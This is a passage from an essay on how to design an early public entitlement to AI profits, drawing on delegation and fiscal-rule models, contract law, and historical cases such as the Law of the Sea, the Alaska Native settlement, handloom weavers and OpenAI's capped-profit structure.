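A tempted government with urgency θ makes the same choice as an untempted one with urgency θ/β, because dividing its objective by β doesn't change how it ranks its options. If θ_max is the greatest possible urgency, a government whose θ is above βθ_max wants to spend more than the designers would approve even at θ_max. Letting such governments choose different amounts achieves nothing, so the designers should hold them all to the same limit. This is why the model's solution always includes a minimum level of saving.

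The best minimum also binds some governments below that point, because in a borderline case the harm from overspending still outweighs the value of the government's information. It starts to bind at the level θ_p where

θ_p = β × (average θ among governments at or above θ_p)

In other words, the minimum is what the designers would choose for the average government that it constrains.

For example, suppose *U* and *W* are logarithms and θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. The designers would then want to save at least 40 of the 100, even in the most urgent case. If β is 0.8 and there is no rule, a government in that case will save only 35.

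| Weight β on the future | Minimum the government must save | Chance that the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | 50 | 100% |

As temptation grows, the minimum rises and the government has less discretion. At a β of 0.5 it has none, although it still knows more than the designers did.

A minimum is the only restriction needed if *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) rises with θ up to θ_p, where *f* is the probability density of θ and *F* is the chance that θ is no higher than a given value. The condition fails if urgent needs become rare too quickly as θ rises. With a β of 0.8, the density can fall by up to 6% for each 1% rise in θ. If it falls faster, the designers can do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts of spending. Governments that would have chosen those amounts must then spend more or less, and in that case enough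 of them spend less to make the restriction worthwhile.

Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected part of this analysis in 2013. The original proofs relied on the assumption that the best arrangement always leaves something to spend in every period. When it doesn't, the best arrangement can include a penalty that destroys some of the money, even in the simple case of two levels of need, where Amador and colleagues had ruled it out. For example, a fund might let a government withdraw everything in an emergency but make it forfeit part of the sum, to deter it from falsely claiming an emergency in an ordinary year. Many retirement accounts also charge for early withdrawals.

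The case for a minimum also depends on there being a limit to how urgent needs can be. Amador and colleagues give an example with no such limit, where extreme needs are fairly common and full flexibility is best. A government that wanted to empty a public AI fund could appeal to this example, since nobody knows how bad a transition to AI might get. But it would have to claim that a request of any size could be honest, and that is hard to accept from the government making the request.

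### Caps, budget rules and escape clauses

Central banks face a similar problem. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) assume that the bank knows more about the economy than the public does and is tempted to keep claiming that conditions call for stimulus. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule caps inflation and leaves the bank free to choose any level below the cap. The cap should be tighter if the temptation is stronger or the bank's private information matters less. If the temptation is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion.

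The limit need not depend on earlier years because Athey and colleagues assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Shocks to an AI-run economy would probably persist, since a year of mass layoffs makes another one more likely. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, found that when shocks persist, the best plan a government could make at the outset gives it looser limits next year if it spends heavily this year. Looser limits do more harm to a government whose needs are low now, because its needs will probably be low next year too and it will overspend. That prospect discourages it from pretending that its needs are high. But a long run of bad years can leave a government that follows the plan with as much debt as it can carry.

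When next year comes, the government would also rather tighten the limits than carry out the plan. If each government can rewrite the rules for the following year, its best option is a plain debt limit that depends on current debt and the latest shock. A plain limit seems the better model for an AI entitlement, because a more elaborate scheme works only if nobody can change it. Even plain limits don't always hold. Halac and Yared note that 80 countries had fiscal rules in 2009, up from 7 in 1990, but that France and Germany informally abandoned theirs in 2003.

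An *escape clause* lets a government break a rule in exceptional circumstances, usually with a penalty. A government might, for example, appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keep the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would hurt the government politically. The banker then follows a strict policy in normal times but gives way in a crisis to avoid dismissal. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who modelled such clauses in the early 1990s, later argued that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility. Overriding it should carry a penalty, but not one so large that no government would ever accept it. The size of the penalty depends on whether the public notices and cares.

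Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, is more sceptical. He considers a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue the currency if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect themselves. Higher wages reduce employment, which gives the government more reason to devalue, even after a modest shock. So the same clause with the same penalty can lead either to rare devaluations or to an outcome far worse than under a permanently fixed rate. A clause that let AI companies suspend payments to the public during a financial crisis might have a similar effect. Lenders who expected the public to absorb part of the loss would lend more freely, which would make a crisis more likely.

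### Delegating without probabilities

Amador and colleagues assume in their model that the designers know how likely each level of need is. Two papers from the second half of 2026 drop that assumption, which makes them more relevant to AI.

*Random Cap* (Jia 2026) assumes that the designers know only the average of what the later decision-maker will learn. A fixed cap can then fail badly. In one example, the decision-maker always wants 0.1 more than the designers do. If the designers' ideal amount is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, they can get exactly what they want by allowing only those two amounts. No cap does as well, because a cap high enough to allow 0.9 also lets the decision-maker choose 0.5 when 0.4 would be right. Jia proves that designers who want the best worst-case result should draw the cap at random from a suitable range and then announce it. The greater the decision-maker's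 bias, the lower the caps should be on average.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designers know nothing about the odds and want to minimise their largest regret, as in the rule in the previous section. The ideal action is a number between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker always prefers an action that is higher by *b*. Regret is the square of the distance from the ideal.

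If the designers can't randomize, they should give the decision-maker complete freedom when *b* is at most 0.5 and none when it is larger. Partial freedom doesn't help, because a decision-maker with any useful freedom will in some situation choose an action that is too high by the full amount *b*. When *b* is 0.5, the largest regret is 0.25 with either complete freedom or none. A lottery that fixes the action at 0.25 with probability one-third, and otherwise allows any action from 0.5 to 1, reduces the largest regret to 0.1875.

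The best lottery reduces it to about 0.167. This lottery always allows a default action of about 0.41, never allows anything between that and about 0.59, and sometimes allows a range of higher actions whose limits vary at random. The gap stops the decision-maker from moving slightly above the default. Someone who would like to do so has to choose between the default and an action that is much too high, and will keep the default unless circumstances really have changed.

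Few legislatures would set a legal cap by lottery, and Jia accepts that literal lotteries of this kind are uncommon. The losing side would also press for another draw. A gap in the permitted reductions is easier to adopt. An agreement could forbid small reductions in the public's guaranteed share and permit a large one only after a formal finding of hardship, so nobody could erode the guarantee by half a percentage point a year. But this works only if the party asking for the reduction would prefer no change to a large one.

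### When the later chooser is on the other side

An AI company that pays a share of its profits to the public would always rather pay less, and would most like to pay nothing, in good years and bad. In the models above, by contrast, the later decision-maker shares the goals of the party that writes the rules but is tempted to depart from them. Athey and colleagues explicitly assume that the central bank maximises society's welfare. The decision-maker in He and colleagues' model wants too much, but it wants more when more would be right, so its choices give the designers useful information.

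As interests diverge, the best lottery in He and colleagues' formula helps less. It reduces the largest regret by a third when *b* is 0.5 but by only about 1% when *b* is 0.9. In the fund example, the later government loses all discretion once β falls to 0.5, so a party with no interest in the public's future, whose β is zero, would have none.

Suppose people in the running example sign an agreement that guarantees them a claim but lets someone else choose its form later. As with a forecast, this beats guessing now only if that person picks the right claim more than half the time. Better information makes the right choice more likely if the person wants the public to benefit, but less likely if they profit from the wrong claim. A company that profits from the wrong claim and knows which one it is will never pick the right one, so the agreement would be worth 20, a third of what people could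 get by guessing.

A legislature could fall anywhere between a tempted version of the public and an opponent of it. Halac and Yared suggest reading β as the chance that today's politicians will still be in power next period. On that reading, a Congress that spends too much of a public AI fund before an election is a tempted version of the public, and the right remedy is a minimum level of saving. A Congress that gets most of its revenue and campaign money from AI companies is closer to an opponent. Since the first kind of Congress could become the second over time, people should restrict later legislatures more tightly than they would if they trusted those legislatures to stay independent.

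People can also keep an agreement flexible without relying on anyone's goodwill. A formula based on figures outsiders can verify, such as a company's revenue, adjusts payments without letting anyone choose the amount. The public can also hold the same class of shares as the founders and executives, who then can't cut the public's dividend without cutting their own. Insiders could still move profits into another company they own alone, but sharing a class of stock aligns their interests much more closely with the public's than a separate fee would.

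### Two thresholds for the partial agreement

Comparing expected values in the running example gave two thresholds for *q*, 25% and 60%. There are two because the partial agreement combines two decisions, whether to secure a minimum now and whether to leave the form of the claim for later, and each has its own break-even point. Let *G* be what people gain by leaving something open if their leverage lasts, and *D* what they lose by leaving it open if their leverage disappears. They should leave it open as long as (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qD*, which means that

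*q* < *G*/(*G* + *D*)

- *The guaranteed minimum.* People who leave it out get 100 instead of 90 if their leverage lasts, but 10 instead of 40 if it doesn't. So *G* is 10, *D* is 30, and they should secure the minimum once *q* is above 25%.
- *The form of the claim.* People who already have the minimum get 90 instead of 60 by leaving the form open if their leverage lasts, and 40 instead of 60 if it doesn't. So *G* is 30, *D* is 20, and they should fix the form too once *q* is above 60%.

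| Chance *q* of losing leverage | Wait | Partial agreement | Fix everything now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 85 | 60 | Wait |
| 25% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 60 | Wait or partial agreement |
| 40% | 64 | 70 | 60 | Partial agreement |
| 60% | 46 | 60 | 60 | Partial agreement or fix everything |
| 80% | 28 | 50 | 60 | Fix everything |

If the wait lasts five years, the thresholds correspond to hazard rates of about 6% and 18% a year. The forecasts of AI progress in the earlier table gave 18 values of *q*. Waiting is best for five of them, the partial agreement for five and fixing everything for eight. The middle range is therefore not a rare case, but the counts can't be treated as votes, because the forecasts concern different events and half the values for Kokotajlo or Legg could be wrong together.

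The partial agreement is also better than simply fixing a quarter of the claim now and leaving the rest open. Both would give people 90 if their leverage lasted, but if they lost it, the partial agreement would give them 40 and the simple split only 22.5. A simple split is never better than both fixing the whole claim now and leaving all of it open. The partial agreement does better because it fixes the parts that people most need to secure early.

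This advantage depends heavily on who gets to settle the open terms, so people need to know that before they leave any open. If the companies could use those terms to reduce the payoff after a loss of leverage from 40 to 25, the partial agreement would be best only when *q* was between 40% and about 46%. If they could reduce it to 22.5 or less, the partial agreement would never be the single best choice.

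### Which parts to fix first

The same test applies to each part of an entitlement. People should fix a part early if their leverage over it is falling fast and they would learn little about it by waiting. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has measured either quantity for separate parts.

| Part | How fast leverage falls | How much waiting would teach | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
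| Existence of a claim | Fast | Little | Fix it |
| Amendment procedure | Fast | Little | Fix it |
| Who holds the claim | Fast once payments start | Some, mainly from trials | Start broad and restrict sales |
| Size | Fast | A fair amount | Fix a minimum and a maximum share |
| Form | Moderately fast | A lot | Leave it open, but fix who chooses |

It is hard to imagine evidence that would make people glad to have no claim. If AI turned out to earn modest profits, paying people a share would cost the companies little. So *G* is close to zero for the existence of a claim, and people should secure a claim even if they think they will probably keep their leverage.

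The amendment procedure deserves equal priority because it determines who benefits from everything left open. Forethought suggests that parties could limit an agreement to about 20 years and negotiate the next stage near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this may have made the treaty possible. But Forethought warns that whoever is stronger at the review will get better terms, and that the parties may race to strengthen their positions beforehand.

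A fixed expiry date is dangerous for people who expect to grow weaker. If their claim lapses when talks fail, the companies can end it by letting the talks fail. If the old terms continue until both sides agree to change them, the companies have to offer something in return for a change. People can then review the terms without risking what they already hold. But a bad claim also continues, and the companies could demand major concessions to release people from it.

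It is easier to include more people in the claim before payments begin, because adding them later reduces the shares of those already being paid. If the entitlement starts with citizens of one country, many voters will have a reason to keep others out. A ban on selling claims, by contrast, is simple to lift later, whereas a government can't easily recover claims that people have already sold, as Russia's vouchers showed. So it makes sense to start with a ban and relax it if trials show that people hold on to their claims.

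Setting the size of the claim as a percentage is safer than setting it as a sum of money, because a percentage grows with the economy. A guaranteed minimum share protects people who later lose their leverage. A maximum share addresses Kydland and Prescott's problem, since companies that fear an unlimited claim may not build. In the data centre example, any maximum up to 50 would work, because the company would then at least recover its costs. The best range depends on how much companies need to earn before they will invest, and people would learn something about that by waiting. Later legislatures could choose the exact figure within the range.

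By waiting, people would learn most about the form of the claim, so the form has the highest threshold. Since the owners will be learning too, people could try to secure now the right to choose later from a fixed list, such as company stock, data centres, land and energy. This would be worth up to 40 more to them than guessing now. Companies would probably ask for a lot in return, because they would know the public will pick whichever claim pays most. If the companies refuse, an independent body might make the choice, provided it is right more than half the time.

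### Safeguards against a bad early deal

Forethought proposes several safeguards for people who may sign an agreement before they understand it. These are mostly meant for private deals in which individuals trade away part of their future resources, and they work less well for an agreement between a whole public and its AI companies.

The most robust safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can stake. If people could commit no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, even a terrible decision would leave them with 90%. Under such a cap, Russian households would have kept most of their vouchers even if they had sold all they were allowed to. Like the minimum-savings rule, the cap lets people do as they like with part of what they have, but not the rest. It must limit total sales over time, because someone who sells 10% of their remaining claim each year will have sold about 65% of the original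 after ten years. A public fund would need a similar limit on what any government could sell, since a cap on individual sales wouldn't stop a legislature from disposing of everyone's shares at once.

A cap also limits the gains from good deals. Someone who understands the risks and badly needs money now could sell only a tenth of the claim. That limit seems acceptable while people can't easily work to earn back what they lose, and a government could raise the cap later.

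*Tests of understanding* would let only people who grasp the stakes enter a deal. Forethought wants such a test to detect good judgement, but admits that people already disagree about where to set the bar for organ donation and euthanasia. Requiring the test for selling a claim is reasonable, because anyone who fails keeps the claim. It would be wrong to require it for receiving one, since that would exclude the people who most need protection. The test also wouldn't apply to the largest decisions, which legislators and company executives will make. It is also unclear what the right answers would be, since experts disagree about which assets will earn the income.

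Forethought's third idea is to *void deals* that were clearly ill-judged when the parties made them. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought suggests broader grounds, possibly with AI systems to help judges apply them. The parties could also agree in advance that a specified future AI model can cancel the deal. It is hard to tell a real mistake from regret after an unlucky outcome.

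In the running example, a sound court would void nothing, because choosing between two equally likely worlds isn't a mistake. But suppose the court is swayed by regret, and whichever side is unhappy with a fixed claim has a chance *v* of overturning it. If people overturn a claim that was wrong for the world that occurred, they exchange it for the right one and gain 80. If the companies overturn one that was right, people get 10 instead of 100. The claim is equally likely to be right or wrong, so on average people gain 40*v* and lose 45*v*. Voiding leaves them slightly worse off even when the court treats both sides equally. If the companies win 60% of their cases and people win 20% of theirs, the claim's value falls from 60 to 41.

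A power to void deals is therefore useful only if the court stays independent of the stronger side, or if only the public can use it. Companies would resist a one-sided right and would offer less in exchange. Both sides might accept a narrower version, in which the public could challenge an agreement only during its first few years, and only by showing that the companies had withheld information. This would discourage the most obvious kind of cheating and would expire while the public was still likely to have some leverage to negotiate a replacement.

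Forethought also suggests restricting how people use resources they gain from a deal, for example by forbidding them to build weapons. For a public fund, the equivalent would be limits on how its managers vote its shares. Forethought accepts that none of its safeguards is completely reliable and that together they would block some good deals. It favours allowing the most robust kinds of deal first and adding others gradually, which is easier when the parties aren't running out of time.

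## Checking whether an early agreement would last

In the running example, a claim that people fix now is worth 60 on average even if they later lose every means of enforcing it. The case for signing early depends heavily on that assumption, but companies that no longer need people's consent may stop paying, and a later legislature may let them.

### What a breakable claim is worth

Suppose an early deal survives with probability *s*₁ and a late one with probability *s*₂. A broken deal pays 10, which is what people get when they have no leverage. Fixing a claim now is then worth

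60*s*₁ + 10(1 − *s*₁) = 10 + 50*s*₁

People who wait can get a deal worth 100 if they keep their leverage, which has probability 1 − *q*, but that deal has to survive too. Waiting is worth

10 + 90*s*₂(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when

*q* = 1 − (5/9)(*s*₁/*s*₂)

| Chance that an early deal survives | Chance that a late deal survives | People should wait if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
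| 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% | 11% |

The choice between signing early and waiting depends only on the ratio of the early deal's chance of surviving to the late deal's. If both deals had a 20% chance of surviving, people would be much worse off, but they should still wait whenever *q* is below 44%. General cynicism about AI companies therefore doesn't favor either option. Either deal could be the more fragile one. An early deal has to last longer and its drafters know less, while a late deal depends on companies that have grown stronger and have less to fear from breaking it. If an early deal is at least 1.8 times as likely to survive as a late one, people should fix a claim now whatever *q* is.

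The case for the partial agreement depends on the same ratio. Suppose all its terms, including those settled later, survive with probability *s*₁. If *s*₁ is less than 72% of *s*₂, the partial agreement is never the best choice, because people do better either by waiting or by fixing everything. If *s*₁ is more than 112.5% of *s*₂, the partial agreement is better than waiting at every *q*.

These formulas assume that a claim's survival doesn't depend on people's leverage, which probably makes early deals look better than they are. Suppose instead that late deals are safe, and that an early claim is safe while people keep their leverage but survives with only probability *s* once they lose it. The break-even *q* is then 4/(4 + 5*s*), which is 44% if the claim always survives, 62% if it survives half the time, and 80% if it survives a fifth of the time. If only people's leverage enforces the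 claim, *s* is zero and the break-even is 100%, so signing early is useful only if something else would still make the companies pay after people lose that leverage.

### What contract law offers

Contracts have always had to cope with futures that the parties didn't foresee. O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, asked how well the usual legal tools would work for agreements that people sign before advanced AI and want to keep afterwards. Three problems make such agreements hard to write:

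- *Uncertainty.* The parties know what could happen but not which of the possibilities will.
- *Indeterminacy.* They don't know what all the possibilities are.
- *Unfamiliarity.* The world they end up in may be strange to them even if they predicted it correctly, as a country is to someone who has never been there.

In the running example, people are uncertain only about which of two worlds they will end up in. They know what each claim would pay in either world, so they can write down who owes what in each case. They can't do this for cases they haven't imagined. O'Keefe's solution is for them to agree in advance to accept certain decisions that someone will make later, within limits they set now. The law offers five ways to do this.

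- *Options.* One party pays for an offer that the other can't withdraw for a fixed period. The holder can learn more before deciding, but can only take or leave the terms.
- *Impossibility.* Courts release a party from a contract when an event destroys a basic assumption behind it.
- *Standards.* The contract sets a general duty, such as using "best efforts", and a court later decides what that required.
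- *Renegotiation.* Certain events oblige the parties to discuss new terms.
- *Third-party resolution.* An expert, a standing panel or an arbitrator settles what the parties can't.

An option is the natural legal form for a right to choose later between stock, land and other assets. But somebody has to list the assets now, so an option doesn't help if the income goes to an asset that nobody listed.

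The legal doctrine of impossibility is narrower than it sounds. In one of O'Keefe's illustrations, a shipowner has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate when war closes the Suez Canal. The voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, but the shipowner must still complete it at the agreed price. The equivalent rule for treaties is even narrower, and O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 2004 that nobody had ever invoked it successfully in court. This mostly helps people with a claim on AI profits, since a company couldn't escape by arguing that the payments had become far larger than it expected. But the public would find it equally hard to escape from a claim that turned out to be poor.

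Standards work best where an industry has customs a court can consult. One American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because publishers know roughly what that means. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure their efforts against. A promise to pay the public a "fair share" of AI profits looks more like the second case. A promise of a percentage of revenue is cruder but easier to enforce.

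Renegotiation is the most dangerous of the five for people who are growing weaker, because new terms, like those of a scheduled review, favour whoever is stronger when they are set. An arbitral tribunal held in 1982 that an obligation to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. The balance can also shift against companies, as it did when governments reopened, after independence, the very generous concessions that foreign companies had obtained in colonies. O'Keefe suggests fixing in advance what happens if talks fail, for example by making the stronger party pay heavily.

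Arbitrators have an advantage over other third parties because courts enforce their awards directly, and a 1958 treaty extends this to most foreign awards. If a company ignores an expert's ruling, the other side usually has to get a court judgment before it can collect. Either way, the loser pays because a court will seize its assets if it doesn't. None of the five tools helps against a company that courts can't or won't act against.

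### Agreements without a court

Great powers have no court above them, so Forethought considers how they might enforce an agreement to share the gains from AI. They could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites and inspections. One of them also limited missile defences, to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation. But building a decisive AI system in secret might be easier than hiding missile silos.

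Each side could also bind itself with AI by giving control of some weapons or infrastructure to systems that automatically punish violations by either side, and letting the other side inspect them. The inspectors would have to establish that the systems would act against their owner, which may be as hard as detecting the original violation.

The two powers could also build a joint enforcement body strong enough to deter either of them, but whoever captured it would control everything it was supposed to protect. Or they could merge functions until a split would hurt both, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but it is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work and thinks leaders may find them too strange to trust.

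Private parties can go to court, but courts may not recognise the promise. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an escrow agent can't hold wealth that nobody has received. People could stake money they already have if governments auctioned new resources, as the United States has auctioned radio frequencies since the 1990s. But if governments gave the resources away, the parties would have to pledge the windfall in advance, and such pledges have little legal support. This is a reason to prefer transferring existing shares to promising future profits. The shares can change hands while the companies still need the public's cooperation, and taking them back would require a new act.

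Mohseni objects that binding institutions only move the problem to whoever enforces them. If a law still binds a powerful AI after people have lost all leverage, another AI or a constraint inside the first one must be enforcing it, and people then depend on how that system treats them. If AI remains a tool, they depend on the people who control it. Giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts wouldn't solve this, because respect for property and contracts lasts only while trade with people is worth more than taking what they have.

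No document enforces itself, as the objection says, but an enforcer can protect the public's claim without caring about the public or fearing it. A court that upholds a pensioner's ten shares applies the same rules to the founder's ten million, and the founder would lose a great deal if share registers became unreliable. A claim with the same legal form as the owners' own wealth is therefore more likely to last than a special payment that a legislature could abolish without affecting anyone else. This protection fails if the owners become strong enough to rewrite the rules for one class of shareholder, or if they no longer need property law to settle disputes among themselves. Past agreements give some idea of how often weaker threats have broken a deal.

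### Mining rules that the miners never accepted

In 1982 a United Nations conference tried to give all of humanity a claim on a resource that nobody was yet mining commercially. The Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". It created an authority to manage them, with its own mining company, the Enterprise.

The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) reproduces the original, very exact production rules alongside those now in force. For up to 25 years, the original rules capped annual nickel production from the seabed at about five years' growth in world demand plus 60% of the growth after mining began. They reserved the first 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and limited any single mining plan to 46,500 tonnes a year. Suppose the world used 600,000 tonnes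 of nickel a year just before the 25 years began, and demand grew by 3% a year. The ceiling in the first year of mining would have been about 108,000 tonnes. After the Enterprise's share, about 70,000 tonnes would have been left for everyone else, enough for one and a half mines of the largest permitted size.

Private miners also had to share their technology with the Enterprise and with developing countries. Governments had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and a later conference could change the rules even for countries that disagreed.

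Developing countries had the votes to pass these terms, but a few industrial countries had nearly all the money and technology needed for mining. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) compares what the Reagan administration objected to with what it later got. President Reagan listed six demands in January 1982 and then refused to sign. Most other industrial countries signed but put off ratifying. Developing countries had something to bargain with, because the Convention covered many other uses of the sea, and even the Reagan administration found most of those provisions acceptable.

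Talks on a revision began in 1990 and became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that the Convention would soon take effect, largely without the countries that could afford to mine. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted new terms by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) cancels the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology, the duty to pay for a mine and the conference's power to impose changes. It also reserves a seat on the authority's 36-member council for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. Any three countries in either of two four-member groups can block most major decisions, and Oxman expected industrial states to control both groups. Miners' payments are also hard to raise, because a new rate applies to an existing contract only if the miner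 chooses it.

The common heritage principle survived, as did the duty to share the benefits fairly. By 2025 the Convention had 169 member states plus the European Union, though not the United States. Commercial mining in the international area had still not begun, so the exact terms disappeared before there was any income to share, and nobody has yet received any money under the general principle.

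The timing was wrong because the negotiators fixed quantities using forecasts of a nickel market and a mining industry that developed differently, and because they did so without the consent of the countries that would have to do the mining. The lack of consent was clear before the Convention opened for signature in December 1982. In the formula, *s*₁ was close to zero for any term that the United States and its allies had rejected. An international agreement on AI profits would have the same weakness if countries without AI companies wrote it and the United States and China stayed out, however many others signed.

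### Land that outlasted the pipeline

Alaska Natives bargained when oil companies badly needed a settlement. Drillers had found a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, and the companies wanted a pipeline to carry the oil south. But Native groups claimed most of the state and had never signed treaties giving it up. The Interior Department had stopped handing over federal land while the claims were unresolved, and in 1970 a federal court blocked construction across land claimed by a Native village. The companies had shown little interest in Native claims before, but now they began to lobby for a deal.

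President Nixon signed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act on 18 December 1971. It provided about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, or roughly 550 acres and $12,000 for each of some 80,000 people. Most of this went to 12 regional and around 200 village corporations, all new and Native-owned. Each eligible person alive on the day of signing could receive 100 shares in a regional corporation. In return, the Act ended Native claims to the rest of Alaska, along with aboriginal hunting and fishing rights.

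Two of the Act's terms soon looked like mistakes. Children born after the signing got no shares unless they inherited them. Shareholders could not sell for 20 years, but from December 1991 they would be able to sell to anyone, so outsiders might buy the corporations and their land. Russians lost their vouchers the same way, but without the 20-year wait. Both dates were in the Act from the beginning, so anyone reading it could have seen the problem. By the mid-1980s several corporations were in financial trouble, and villagers were telling public hearings that they feared losing their land.

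Congress passed amendments in 1987, which became law in February 1988. They kept the ban on sales in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and they let corporations issue shares to people born after 1971. Several regional corporations have since issued shares to people in this group.

By the time Alaska Natives got the settlement repaired, they had lost the leverage that produced it, because the pipeline had opened in 1977. But they had land, companies with staff and lawyers, and votes in a small state. Their early claim had given them new leverage, which a yearly payment from Congress might not have done. The repair also cost the oil companies almost nothing, which helped. The amendments are weak evidence that Congress would have agreed to a larger settlement in 1987, or to any settlement if Alaska Natives had waited until then to ask.

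Alaska is therefore the best precedent for signing early. It supports starting with a ban on sales, and it suggests that people can correct some mistakes later if the claim leaves them organised and reasonably rich. But it also shows the danger of a hurried bargain, because no later amendment restored the land and rights that the Act had extinguished.

### The guarantee that Parliament refused

English cotton weavers asked for protection while manufacturers still depended on them. In 1807 about 130,000 people signed petitions for a legal minimum wage. Some 200,000 people wove cotton on handlooms at the time, and power looms were rare. The House of Commons rejected a minimum wage bill in 1808, and a large strike around Manchester won only temporary increases.

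By the usual estimates, a handloom weaver's average earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Prices also fell after 1813, but by much less. Parliamentary committees heard the weavers again in the 1830s, and the Commons again declined to regulate their pay.

Most of the fall came too early for machines to explain it. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, and reached 55,000 only around 1829. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so people kept entering the trade and undercutting one another, while war and its aftermath disrupted demand. In Mohseni's model, too, interchangeable suppliers lose their bargaining power even when the buyer still needs the work. The early signs were falling piece rates and a growing number of weavers, both apparent by 1808, and someone watching only for the arrival of machines would have missed them.

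The weavers didn't choose to wait, though their case is usually used as a warning about waiting. They asked and were refused, because most of them couldn't vote and unions were illegal. Being needed by an industry doesn't by itself give workers leverage over the legislature.

A minimum wage for handloom weavers also probably would not have lasted. In 1812, Glasgow weavers won a ruling under old laws that let magistrates set wages. Employers refused to pay, the strike that followed collapsed, and Parliament repealed the laws in 1813. London's silk weavers did better under a special Act that had magistrates fix their rates from 1773, but much of the work moved to towns where the Act didn't apply, and Parliament repealed it in 1824. A minimum wage was also the wrong claim to make, because by the 1830s the income was going to mill owners, and a high legal wage for handweaving would have given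 them another reason to buy power looms. People who ask today for guaranteed jobs or wages in an AI-run economy risk making the same mistake.

### A cap that lasted six years

OpenAI has come closer than any other company to making an early agreement on AI wealth. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a profit-making arm to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity.

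The nonprofit controlled the company and could decide which investors to admit, but it needed more of their money every year. In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap on investors' returns rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within a decade. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly got the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years.

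OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the capped returns with ordinary shares, and completed the change on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether humanity lost by the exchange depends on how rich the company becomes. Let *K* be the most that investors and staff could have received under the caps, and *V* what the company eventually pays out in total. The old arrangement would have given the nonprofit *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* was below *K*. The new one gives it 0.26*V*, ignoring the extra shares and any later dilution, so the old claim is worth more only if *V* is above about 1.35*K*. The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and lost if OpenAI earns a large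 part of the world's income. A public entitlement is mainly for the second case. Still, a charity's directors could reasonably have preferred a certain $130 billion to a small chance of much more.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could act as outside enforcers, so OpenAI needed them not to object. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board. But the officials allowed OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' profits, and members of the public, who were supposed to benefit from the cap, had no right to enforce it themselves.

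Investors won an exception before the cap had limited anybody's profits, which was the first sign of trouble. The cap restricted the people whose money OpenAI needed in each new funding round, so they had regular chances to ask for its removal. An entitlement would be safer if companies could change it only with the agreement of someone who doesn't need their money.

### How long constitutions last

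We can't estimate *s*₁ from four cases. They are famous partly because something went wrong, and a writer defending early agreements could have chosen others, such as Alaska's permanent fund, which dates from 1976 and has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Agreements that nobody signed leave few traces, so the harm from waiting is harder to see than the harm from a bad deal. We also can't rerun the events of 1971 or 1982 with a different date to check that timing made the difference.

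The cases are also too optimistic a guide to whether an early agreement would last, because mining companies, mill owners and Congress all continued to need large numbers of people as workers, customers, taxpayers or voters. No past agreement has had to last through a period when the stronger side did not need other people.

A larger sample avoids the first problem but not the second. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on nearly every national constitution since 1789. Like entitlements, constitutions are hard to change, meant to last, and dependent on people who could often gain by breaking them. Elkins and his colleagues estimate that half are gone within about 19 years. If the risk of ending were constant, it would be 3.6% a year, and only 16% of constitutions would survive 50 years.

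Suppose early and late deals both face that yearly risk from the day the parties sign them. If people need five years to learn which world they are in, the early deal has five more years in which to fail. It is then 83% as likely as the late deal to be in force at any later date, and the break-even *q* rises from 44% to 54%. If learning takes ten years, the break-even *q* rises to 61%. The ordinary political risk to a deal is therefore a moderate reason to wait longer, and it could easily matter less than whether the companies need permits when the parties bargain.

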